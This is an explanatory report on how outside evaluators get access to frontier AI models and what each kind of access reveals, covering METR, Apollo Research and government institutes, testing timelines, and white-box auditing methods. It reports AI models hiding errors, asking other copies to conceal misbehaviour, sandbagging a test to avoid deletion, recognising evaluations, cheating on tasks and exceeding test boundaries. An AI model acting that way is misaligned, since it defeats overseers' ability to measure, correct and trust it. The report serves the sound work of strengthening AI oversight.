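# Third-party access to frontier AI models: what each kind adds to safety, what it costs in security, and how hard it is to obtain

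## What outside evaluators can be given access to

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. A few companies build these models, including OpenAI (ChatGPT and the GPT series), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). They run their own safety tests before deciding what to release. A third-party evaluator is a person or organization outside the developer that tests the developer's models or reviews its evidence.

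Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons why the public cannot check AI companies' work directly: some of the relevant information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic's alternative is to show the information to a few outsiders and have them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. The value of those conclusions depends heavily on what the outsiders were allowed to see.

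### The pilots of 2023

In early 2023 ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center, tested versions of GPT-4 and Claude to see whether a model able to act on a computer could acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new obstacles. The testers thought it highly unlikely that casual users could get those versions close to doing this without fine-tuning them (training them further on the users' own examples). The team's first public note on the work is dated 17 March 2023, and the team renamed itself METR that December.

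OpenAI let the team test several early versions of GPT-4, but not the version it released, and the team could not fine-tune any of them. The released version could take in more text at once and was better at solving problems, and either improvement might have changed the result. OpenAI wrote in the safety document it published with the model that a reliable judgement would need tests of the final version and fine-tuning by the evaluators.

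METR objected when some people began to call it an auditor. It said that it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude, and that its work on them consisted of informal pilots of what an audit might involve, or research collaborations. METR had worked under a non-disclosure agreement, so it was neither entitled nor obliged to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. There was also no formal expectation that its findings would affect the decision to release. Calling the work an audit wrongly suggests that METR was in a position to raise the alarm.

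*AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a 2024 survey by the blog AI Lab Watch, found only one recent case in which a developer had given an independent evaluation organisation a model before release: Google DeepMind had shared Gemini with the UK government's AI Safety Institute. Even then, the testers got a model with its safety training in place and could not fine-tune it. AI Lab Watch later added that outside testers of Gemini 1.5 Pro could switch off its safety filters. METR, which many people assumed had standing access, seemed to have had none since the first half of 2023. The survey left out red-teaming, in which experts in fields such as biology each spend about ten hours trying to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model, because this is far less work than developing a proper suite of evaluations, which may take some 10,000 hours. The survey also relied on public information,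 so it may have missed some sharing that companies kept quiet about.

By November 2026, METR had tested unreleased models, reviewed Anthropic's written risk assessments, and made three-week attempts to defeat the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents.

### From training to release

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model on which METR reported in June 2026, is a convenient one to follow through its life.

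Outside evaluators can be given access as early as training. A developer trains a model on a very large body of text and then, usually, by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring rule assigns rewards, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. Along the way the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model at that moment. An outsider who could query these checkpoints and see the rewards could work out when a bad habit appeared and what may have encouraged it. For example, OpenAI found on its own that Sol had begun during training to leave instructions for future versions of itself, advising them to hide errors from the user, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. METR's list of what it received for Sol includes no intermediate checkpoints, but under a pilot that OpenAI agreed in November 2026,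 the research organisation Apollo Research will be able to query them for certain models.

Developers also use models internally for their own code and research, often well before customers have access, and a model that misbehaves there can do harm without ever being released. For this reason, METR argued in January 2025 that testing before public release is not an adequate framework for managing risk. To evaluate internal use, outsiders would mostly want records of what the model did, which alarms it triggered, and how staff interpreted them. OpenAI shared some incidents of this kind with METR, including attempts by Sol to get another running copy to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

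METR (2026) found the incidents partly reassuring, because if OpenAI's monitoring caught misconduct this overt, it would probably also catch something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. But a later model with a much cleaner record could be more worrying, because it might have learned to escape the monitoring. METR says that no ordinary test before release could settle whether it had. An evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

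Outside evaluators can test a model in the weeks before release, when it is nearly finished and the company can still change its mind. METR did its own testing of Sol at this stage. OpenAI let it send requests to the final checkpoint and to a version without the refusals or filters that customers meet. METR could also read the raw chain of thought, the unedited text in which the model reasons before it answers. Sol cheated so often on METR's software tasks that METR would not call any of its measurements robust. METR drew on benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far ahead of its rivals. Evaluators can be given deeper access than this, as far as the model's internal workings.

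After release, anyone with an account can test the model, but only in the form that customers get. Developers can also continue to grant special access. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* provides for risk assessment both during development and after deployment. Some flaws may surface only after release, when many hostile users attack the safeguards, which is too late to inform the original decision to release.

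### The model, its training and its safeguards

For its November 2026 agreements, OpenAI listed what evaluators may receive: saved checkpoints, the company's code, the data it uses to train and test its models, the systems that monitor them, technical documents, and conversations with the people who did the work (quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). Checkpoints give evaluators a model to test. Training data and training code give them information about how the model came to be the way it is. Monitoring systems and the developer's own test results give them information about safeguards, the measures that keep a capable model from causing harm. Anthropic similarly says that a good evaluation requires access not only to the models but also to information about how the company trained them and how their safeguards work, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede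 a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

Evaluators with access to a model can observe its behaviour but often cannot tell why it behaves that way. METR was reassured about Sol partly by OpenAI's practice of not training against the chain of thought, which means not penalising the model for what it wrote in its reasoning. If OpenAI had penalised it, the model might have learned to write innocent reasoning while still misbehaving, and a tester who read that reasoning could easily have missed the misbehaviour. How far evaluators can trust a test therefore depends on how the model was trained. Information about safeguards also helps. Testers who fail to get past a filter learn only that those particular attempts failed, but knowing how the filter works would help them identify where it is likely to break.

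Evaluators must often take the information a developer gives them on trust. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage risk, the non-public evidence consisted of existing internal documents, written answers to METR's questions and interviews with key employees. METR had to assume good faith behind many of the claims, and it warned that its methods would not hold up against a developer that tried to game the review.

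The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of frontier developers, describes two stages of risk assessment inside a company. Staff first ask whether a model has crossed a threshold of dangerous capability, and if it has, whether the mitigations are good enough. Outsiders can help at either stage. They can review the developer's work, which requires documents and, to rerun the tests, a nearly identical version of the model. They can apply their own methods, which requires more time with the model. Or they can provide expertise the company lacks, though they are then more like extra staff than a check on the company.

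The Frontier Model Forum also holds that evaluators should get only "the minimum information necessary". That is sensible security practice, but it works only if someone knows in advance which information is necessary. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, argued for talking to employees because "they tell you what you're missing."

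### Who the evaluators are

Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, estimates in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. The best known are small research organisations, mostly nonprofits. METR measures how well models carry out long software and research tasks on their own, and reviews developers' arguments about risk. Apollo Research looks for models that covertly work against their developers' intentions. Transluce has taken on the job of finding gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. SecureBio assesses whether a model's knowledge of biology could help someone build a weapon.

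Commercial firms do similar work. Irregular has run hacking tests on Anthropic's models. Goodfire studies OpenAI's models while they are still in training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers. Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture, does evaluations for Anthropic, and Accenture has separately agreed to promote Anthropic's tools to other companies. NPR noted that neither company addressed the potential conflict of interest in its press release.

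Nonprofit evaluators also have ties to AI companies, though less obvious ones. METR takes no payment from the companies, but they give it early access and free computing, which METR says gives it an incentive to stay on cordial terms. Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with people at the companies. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, doubts that evaluators can avoid such ties altogether, since anyone with the expertise will probably have crossed paths with the developers. Experts in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* also point out that developers pick their evaluators.

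The other evaluators are government institutes. The UK's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, aims to give governments an empirical understanding of how safe frontier systems are. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Both countries belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose ten members also include Kenya, Singapore and the European Union.

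CAISI, the US government's testing centre, works by agreement with developers and cannot demand a model or block its release. All five major American developers had voluntarily signed up by May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, but the centre had no permanent legal standing. The White House was reportedly considering a compulsory review at the time. As of September 2026, no law yet required third-party evaluation, according to NPR.

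Governments have classified information and secure places to use it in testing. A company may have no staff cleared to judge whether its model reveals something important about, for example, nuclear weapons. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* provides for tests in classified environments, with evaluators from across the government. Developers also frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards.

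Government testing may leave officials well informed, but the public learns little from it. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, and its announcement includes none of the findings. A nonprofit's published report tells the public something, within limits set by its contract with the company. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report on Sol, and OpenAI could lawfully have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR says the review did not change its conclusions or tone, but it cautions that the evaluation "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight".

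### Assurance, security cost and difficulty

One can compare all these kinds of access on three measures.

Assurance is how much a result justifies confidence in a stated safety claim. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) similarly describes outside assessments as a way to confirm claims or add evidence for them. The claim must be specific, because the same test can be strong evidence for one claim and no evidence for another. For example, testing a model with its safeguards off gives direct evidence about whether it knows how to make a pathogen more dangerous, but doesn't show whether a customer could get that help from the version on sale.

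The security risk of giving access is the added chance that weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), trade secrets or dangerous capabilities reach people who should not have them, or that a test itself does damage. The last risk has already come up at two developers. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside partners had seen models act beyond the intended boundaries of a test. Such evaluations can involve deliberately lowering safeguards. IT Brief New Zealand reports that Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations after it found signs that models under test might have reached the internet.

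Difficulty means how hard it is to get a company to agree to access, including any refusals, conditions and delays. For example, SecureBio negotiated five business days to test OpenAI's model Astra before its release, but got four. A voluntary standard adopted by several evaluators says that at least 20 are often necessary.

The safety value of access, its security risk and the difficulty of obtaining it don't rise and fall together, and companies sometimes hold back access that would be safe to give. Sixteen more days for SecureBio would have meant the same people testing the same model, with little added risk of a leak and probably a good deal more assurance, but companies are reluctant to give evaluators time before a launch. Companies fairly often hand over safeguards-off versions for hacking tests, despite the obvious risk. The AI Lab Watch survey listed demonstrations of models misbehaving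 among the things that might leak if companies shared models early. Such a leak would mostly hurt the company's reputation, so the possibility helps explain why access is hard to obtain but is weak evidence that access is dangerous.

Evaluators' need for information about training, however, does conflict with companies' interest in keeping it secret. A person familiar with past negotiations told Reuters that what a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be what an evaluator needs to judge the risk.

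## How deeper access to a model changes what a test can show

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) is largely the source of the argument that outside testers need to see inside a model. At the time, as far as was publicly known, auditors of the leading closed models had little more than black-box access, meaning they could enter inputs and read the outputs. There are far too many possible inputs to try them all, so a black-box tester has to guess which ones matter, and the result depends on those guesses. The tester can prove that a failure exists by producing it, but can't prove that no others remain.

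Casper and colleagues define white-box access as full access to a model's weights and activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing an input), and the ability to train the model further. Grey-box access covers the many arrangements between black-box and white-box access.

### From the public interface to the weights

A tester with an ordinary account can find out what the product does. If it gives out working instructions for a dangerous pathogen, the tester has proof that it is dangerous. If it refuses, the tester doesn't know whether the model lacks the knowledge or a safeguard blocked the answer. Limits on the number of requests may also keep the sample too small for meaningful statistics. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this level, known as black-box access, as the minimum for an informative audit. It argues that the results reflect how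 the system behaves in practice, that the same test works on any model whatever its internal design, and that the risks are lower than with deeper access. These are good reasons to include black-box tests in every audit, but they don't help a tester interpret a refusal.

With a safeguards-off version, the tester can ask the same question and see whether the model knows the answer, without being falsely reassured by a refusal. If the tester can also switch the filters on and off, running the same prompts both ways shows how much protection the filters add to the model's own training. A poor score could still mean that the model is incapable, that the tester asked badly, or that the model is holding back.

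Raw chain of thought helps to tell these apart. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which OpenAI's model o3 took a chemistry test that came with a hidden note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers and then submitted a failing set. Anyone who saw only the score would have concluded that o3 was bad at chemistry. Researchers call such deliberate underperformance sandbagging. But reading the reasoning exposes sandbagging only when the model writes down what it is doing, and Casper and colleagues note that the reasons language models give for their decisions tend not to match how they reached them.

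Some developers have also let evaluators see the probabilities behind each answer. A language model gives each candidate for the next word, or piece of a word, a probability, then picks one. Suppose a model gives a harmful one-word answer once in a thousand tries. A tester who asks a hundred times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it, but one who can read the probabilities would find it on the first request.

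Fine-tuning lets the tester change the model. Safety training can stop a model from showing a capability without removing it, and further training on a few examples can bring it back. Testers therefore can't assume a capability is gone because prompts no longer draw it out. Fine-tuning also works against sandbagging, at least in the laboratory. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest staged by the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, in which one team trained models to hide abilities and another tried to catch them. Prompting was unreliable, but training on a single worked example restored the full ability on every task where a model had been hiding it. The method needs a correct answer to train on, which open-ended research may not have.

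With access to activations and weights, a tester can look for things that never appear in the model's output. A common tool is the probe, a simple classifier trained to judge from the activations alone whether, for example, the model is being honest. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor checking whether a model panders to its users' politics. A black-box auditor can only look for pandering in the model's answers. If no classifier could tell from the activations whether the user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't pander, because a model can't adapt its answers to information that its activations don't represent.

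Testers with this access can also steer the model, adding or suppressing a pattern of activations associated with some concept to see how the behaviour changes. They can search for inputs that make the model fail by using gradients, which measure how the output would respond to small changes in the input or in the model's internals. These methods might expose a model that recognises a test, behaves well because of it, and writes nothing suspicious. The false reassurance such a model gives is the hardest kind to detect by other means.

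Testers don't need their own copy of the weights for any of this. Casper and colleagues suggest an interface that lets auditors run their own analyses while the model stays on the developer's servers, and *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes secure hardware for a similar purpose.

### Levels of access and levels of assurance

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into three levels. Each level covers access to the model, what the developer tells the evaluators, and how much time they get.

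| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries before release; checkpoints; a version without harmlessness training; raw chain of thought; filters that evaluators can switch off | Topics covered in and excluded from the training data; the model's standing instructions and tools; statements about internal test results; the design and performance of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
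| AL2 | All of AL1, plus fine-tuning on the evaluators' own data; control over how the model picks its words; word probabilities; the filters' responses | All of AL1, plus detailed descriptions of how the developer ran its tests; settings used when the model runs | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | All of AL2, plus activations and gradients; fine-tuning towards any objective the evaluators specify; direct access to the filters | All of AL2, plus a detailed breakdown of the training data; full internal test reports and transcripts; filter thresholds; rules on which employees can use the model | More than 20 business days |

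Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for releases with a significant jump in capability, and AL3 for a step change or when the release decision depends on the results. They believe the levels match three standards of access in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They think companies could offer AL2 today. AL3 was still hypothetical in January 2026, since they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model. Without intermediate checkpoints, METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol would fall slightly short even of AL1.

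Researchers disagree about what "black-box", "grey-box" and "white-box" mean. Charnock and colleagues count raw chain of thought as black-box access, although it exposes part of the model's working. They class most fine-tuning as grey-box, while Casper and colleagues class it as white-box. A "black-box" evaluation could therefore mean a few days with a chat window or a month with a model that has its safeguards off and all of its reasoning visible. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends that everyone adopt the same terms. Until they do, a list of what the evaluators had access to is more useful to readers than a label.

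The access table in Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), *Frontier AI Auditing*, covers much more than the model. Direct access to the system is one of its six categories:

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| System access | Querying the released version and versions with few safeguards; fine-tuning; activations, gradients and chain of thought; weights; the rules that route a request to one of several models |
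| System information | Training documents; earlier versions of the model; test results; logs; records of computing use |
| Governance and process | Board minutes; decision logs; incident reports; signed statements by management; staff interviews |
| Operations and context | Sitting in on meetings; following a procedure from start to finish; messages about safety incidents |
| External feedback | User complaints; correspondence with regulators and researchers |
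| Public information | Company reports; regulatory filings; published research; press coverage |

Brundage and colleagues also grade how much confidence an audit deserves, from AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) to AAL-4. In an AAL-1 audit, which usually takes a few weeks, auditors have black-box access and largely accept the company's statements at face value. They can catch dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out, but will miss those that need sophisticated elicitation. At AAL-2, auditors spend months with grey-box access, reproduce some of the company's own tests, and check that the model they examined is the one customers get. At AAL-3, they have white-box access and the authority to examine any system or decision over several years. An AAL-4 audit should be reliable even if the company actively tries to deceive its auditors. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought neither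 AAL-3 nor AAL-4 was feasible yet.

White-box access alone doesn't raise an audit to AAL-3. Auditors could study every weight of a model and still not know that the company was running a different one internally.

### What a clean result is worth

As an example of an AAL-1 conclusion, Brundage and colleagues imagine auditors reporting that, in three weeks of testing, they found no evidence that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. How reassuring that is depends on how likely the test was to find such evidence if the system could help.

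A calculation with invented numbers makes this concrete. Before testing, evaluators put the chance that a model has some dangerous capability at 10%. Their test gives no false alarms, so a harmless model always passes. If p is the prior chance and s is the share of dangerous models that the test catches, the chance that a model is dangerous even though it passed is

p(1−s) / (p(1−s) + 1 − p)

If 100 of 1,000 such models are dangerous and s is 50%, the test catches 50 of the dangerous ones. The other 50 pass along with the 900 harmless models, so 50 of the 950 models that pass are dangerous, or about 5.3%. If s is 90%, only 10 of 910 are, or 1.1%. If s is 10%, because dangerous models usually behave well when they recognise a test, 90 of 990 are, or 9.1%. In that last case the evaluators have learned almost nothing, since 10% of the models were dangerous to begin with, but they would report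 the same clean result in all three cases.

An extra test helps if it catches dangerous models that the others miss. If two tests each independently catch half of the dangerous models, passing both lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to 2.7%. If the same models detect both tests and pass them, the chance stays at 5.3%, the same as after one test. So a new kind of access can help more than further weeks of the same kind of testing.

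The assumption of no false alarms is generous. If the test catches 90% of dangerous models but also flags 30% of harmless ones, an alarm raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to only 25%. A company could then reasonably doubt the alarm, and evaluators would need more evidence to persuade it to delay a release.

### Evaluation awareness

The case where s is 10% is invented, but there is evidence that models recognise tests and behave differently in them. O'Brien, citing Anthropic's safety documentation for Claude Opus 4.6, reports that the UK AI Security Institute found the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. The model disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%, so a tester who relied on its written reasoning would have missed most of the cases in which it recognised a test.

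Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with Brundage's auditing organisation AVERI, argues from findings like these that white-box access has become necessary. A deceptive model that recognises a test could behave harmlessly during it and differently in use. Outsiders currently detect this recognition mainly by reading the model's chain of thought, but a model can recognise a test without writing that down. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to assume that evaluation awareness materially affects every black-box result. It asks companies for raw chain of thought, fine-tuning access, models with reduced safeguards and access to activations. If a company steers its own model to stop it recognising tests, Apollo wants outsiders to be able to do the same.

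Its evidence that awareness changes behaviour comes partly from a project with OpenAI. When the researchers removed o3's remarks about being in a test from its reasoning, the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such remarks in a separate comparison, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. They did both by editing the text of the model's reasoning, without touching its activations. The experiment shows that evaluators need more than a chat window, and would be a good reason to let them edit a model's reasoning. It provides little evidence about whether they need access to the model's internals.

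The better evidence for white-box access comes from Anthropic's own tests of a model called Mythos Preview, which Apollo also cites. Anthropic found signs of unspoken evaluation awareness in the model's activations 6.5% of the time, while the model put such awareness into words 0.8% of the time. When Anthropic suppressed the patterns associated with awareness in Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour increased. These results seem to give good support to Apollo's demand that outsiders get the same tools as the company's own testers, because an outsider who can't suppress the awareness is running a weaker test than the company has already run.

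The figures don't fully support Apollo's assumption that awareness always distorts results. Nobody has an independent record of when a model believes it is in a test, so a figure such as 6.5% depends on how well the tool reads the activations. Steering is also hard to interpret. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a study of six models with public weights, found that the models' internal representations, their statements, and their responses to steering could differ. In one family of models, the internal signal stopped growing after an early stage of training, while the effects of steering grew with every stage. So if a model misbehaves more under steering, evaluators can't assume they are seeing how it would act if it believed the situation was real.

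How much the argument matters also depends on what the evaluators are testing. To find out whether a model can do something dangerous, they may be able to recover a hidden ability by fine-tuning the model on correct answers. They can't use this method to find out whether a model would choose to deceive someone, because training it to deceive or not to deceive changes the tendency they are trying to measure. For tests of what a model would choose to do, its activations may be the only thing left to examine. Apollo specialises in these tests and would be among the evaluators to gain from the access it recommends.

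### What white-box methods have found so far

Researchers can measure how well these methods work by planting a behaviour in a model and checking whether testers find it. One encouraging result comes from *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), which planted three hidden objectives in each of two open models, including one to promote a fictional dessert brand. The method picked out internal features that were between about 5 and 22 times as active when the model was acting on a planted objective, and suppressing them eliminated the behaviour. But the researchers already had prompts that made the models display their objectives, so an auditor with the same prompts could have noticed the dessert promotion by reading the answers.

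*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) often found substantial bias where a conventional black-box test showed little. It then confirmed the bias with a different black-box test, so a better-designed black-box audit might also have found it.

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested how much white-box tools help when a model's own explanations may be missing or false. The researchers trained 720 copies of a small model to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. Some copies explained their rules honestly, some gave no explanation, and some confidently described a false rule. An AI agent saw ten decisions, sometimes with the output of a white-box tool, and had to predict the rest. When the explanations were honest, asking the model worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When they were missing or false, tools based on gradients improved accuracy by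 3 to 5 percentage points. Several better-known methods gave no reliable benefit, including sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that people can interpret. White-box access therefore helped only a little in the situation that matters for deception, where the model's own account is worthless.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used a larger model and less artificial behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. The 56 resulting models mostly did not admit to their behaviour, and an AI investigator tried to identify it using different tools. With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second model to write many varied openings, which the model under test continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. White-box tools raised the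 average success rate on the easier models from 40.2% to 46.9%, but made almost no difference on models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations. One form of steering, meant to make the models more honest, cut the overall success rate to 22.3%.

If these success rates applied to real dangers, with a prior chance of 10% and no false alarms, a clean result from chat alone would leave a 6.7% chance of danger, and one from the best tool would leave 4.5%. These figures are only a rough guide, because every model in AuditBench had a hidden behavior, so the benchmark couldn't measure false alarms. The investigator was also a fairly small AI model, and it often failed to use good evidence that its tools had found. Human specialists might get more out of the white-box tools. But the best tool needed only an interface slightly more flexible than a chat window, which is a much smaller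 request to make of a company than access to the model's activations.

### Whether outsiders have time to use it

The sandbagging contest is the closest thing to a trial of white-box testing under working conditions. A team of three or four people received five models, two of which were hiding abilities, and had 160 person-hours to identify those two by reading transcripts, trying prompts and using probes. They caught one, missed the other, and wrongly flagged the three other models, including a disguised copy of the harmless model they were using for comparison.

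The probes had pointed to the sandbagging model that the team missed, but Taylor and colleagues explain that the team didn't trust them enough to act on it. Harmless quirks, such as a habit of using double negatives, also set the probes off, and the team had no good way to correct for this. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites similar difficulties elsewhere, with probes varying between models and carrying over poorly from one kind of deception to another.

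The team then got 80 more hours and permission to train the models. Fine-tuning exposed the sandbagging model they had missed, but they still classified only two of the five models correctly. They now cleared the other sandbagging model, which underperformed only on a hacking task that required tools, because they ran out of time to set up training for that type of task. Later analysis showed that this training would have raised its score by 35 percentage points. Fine-tuning sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, one by 10 points, so it was better at recovering hidden abilities than at proving that a model had been sandbagging.

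One contest with five models can't establish a success rate, and models deliberately trained to hide things may be harder cases than ordinary training would produce. But the time limit was realistic: the first phase took about a week's work for four people, and miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists outside evaluations that lasted from under a week to two weeks. The contestants could prepare their methods beforehand, but they never tried sparse autoencoders during the contest, because training one for each model would have taken too long.

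Outsiders who get activations a week before release may therefore have little use for them unless much of the work is already done. The developer could do some of it by sharing the probes and steering tools its staff built for the model, along with an earlier version of the model for comparison. Evaluators would have to check that the tools work before relying on them, but that should take less time than building their own. If they have only a few days, they would probably learn more from a model without safeguards that they can fine-tune.

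## Testing a model before its release

If evaluators find a serious problem before a model's release, the company can postpone the launch, restrict it or change the model. METR lists fifteen model evaluations between March 2023 and September 2026. It did twelve of them in partnership with either OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three covered models from Chinese developers, who took no part.

### From agreement to publication

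An evaluation starts with an agreement about what the evaluators will test, how long they will have and who may see the report first. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement. Its agreement for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, was unpaid and covered only the model's effect on AI research and development (METR, 2026). METR therefore gave no view on whether Opus 5.5 does what its developers intend.

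The company then supplies a checkpoint, usually through an interface that keeps the weights on its own servers. METR had the advantage of testing Sol's final checkpoint, but for GPT-4.5 it tested an earlier checkpoint than the one OpenAI released. The UK AI Security Institute got an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apollo Research received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 and another two days later.

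A company that waits for the final model before giving evaluators access has little time to act on their findings before release. Sharing an earlier checkpoint allows more time, but later training may change the behaviour that the evaluators measured. A reasonable compromise is to do most of the testing on an early checkpoint and repeat the most important tests on the final model.

The next stage is elicitation, in which evaluators try to find the most the model can do. They give it tools, rewrite their instructions and let it use more computing power. The AI Security Institute found that raising the usual caps on computing power changes both the measured capability of models and the difficulty of the tasks they can solve. A poor score in a hurried test may therefore reflect the limits on computing power more than the model's ability.

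Long tasks also use up the available days. The institute has a test in which a model must take over a simulated company network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours to solve it, at a cost of $429. SecureBio had six calendar days with the same model for its biology tests. Evaluators can run several attempts at the network test at once, but if they want to study each attempt and improve their tools before the next, six days leave time for three attempts at most.

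Evaluators usually send the company their findings before publishing them. METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and sent OpenAI preliminary results on 1 August, six days before the release. Its tests of o1-preview, an earlier OpenAI model, ended three days before launch. A company might adjust a filter or add a warning in that time, but it could hardly retrain the model and have outsiders test it again.

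The company alone decides whether to release the model. The findings then appear in its system card (the safety document a developer publishes with a model), on the evaluator's website, or in both. METR's summary for Opus 5.5 appeared in both on launch day. Other results come later. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, but METR's report on it is dated 4 April.

### How long evaluators get

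miclchen compiled the testing periods that companies and evaluators have disclosed, using an AI model for the research and spot-checking the results. The table below also includes SecureBio's time with GPT-6 Astra, from NPR, and METR's time with Claude Opus 5.5.

| Company | Model and launch | Evaluator | Disclosed period |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1-preview and o1-mini, September 2024 | METR | 6 days and 12 days |
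| OpenAI | GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| OpenAI | o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| OpenAI | GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of work, with first access four weeks before launch |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | SecureBio | 4 business days |
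| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Less than a week each |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute, CAISI | 8 days and one week |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute, CAISI | 3 working days and one week |
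| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | External testing groups | "A number of weeks" |

These figures may not represent the industry, because many models went through outside testing of undisclosed length. METR's report on Sol, for example, doesn't give the number of days. The entries also measure slightly different things, since some count days of access and others count days of work.

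Even so, most of the periods are well below the 20 business days that the evaluators' own standard describes as often necessary. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is likewise appropriate for most systemic risks. GPT-5 comes closest among the recent models. METR first got access four weeks (20 business days) before the launch, though it's unclear whether it kept that access to the end. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice.

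Evaluators with a few days can run tests they have already built, but they struggle when a model's behavior calls for new ones. This happened to Apollo with Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, and it decided not to give a formal assessment. Anthropic released the model on 5 February 2026, twelve days after Apollo received its first checkpoint.

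Launch dates can also leave a company's own testers with too little time. In 2024, three anonymous OpenAI employees told the Washington Post that the company had rushed its safety tests to meet GPT-4o's launch date (Ayag, *GPT-4o launched with rushed safety tests, OpenAI employees say*). One said that OpenAI had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the process had been stressful for staff.

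### GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI gave METR fairly generous access to Sol. METR received the final checkpoint, the version without safeguards, the raw chain of thought, a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk.

METR set out to measure Sol's time horizon: the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. It fits a curve to the results. The chance of success on a task of length t is roughly

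1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

This works well when the model fails often enough on the longest tasks to show where the curve drops. METR's tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. In an invented example where β is 0.7 and a model completes 80% of the day-long tasks, its time horizon is about 174 hours. At 85%, it is about 286 hours. A few extra successes on the longest tasks would add more than 100 hours, even though METR had no task nearly that long.

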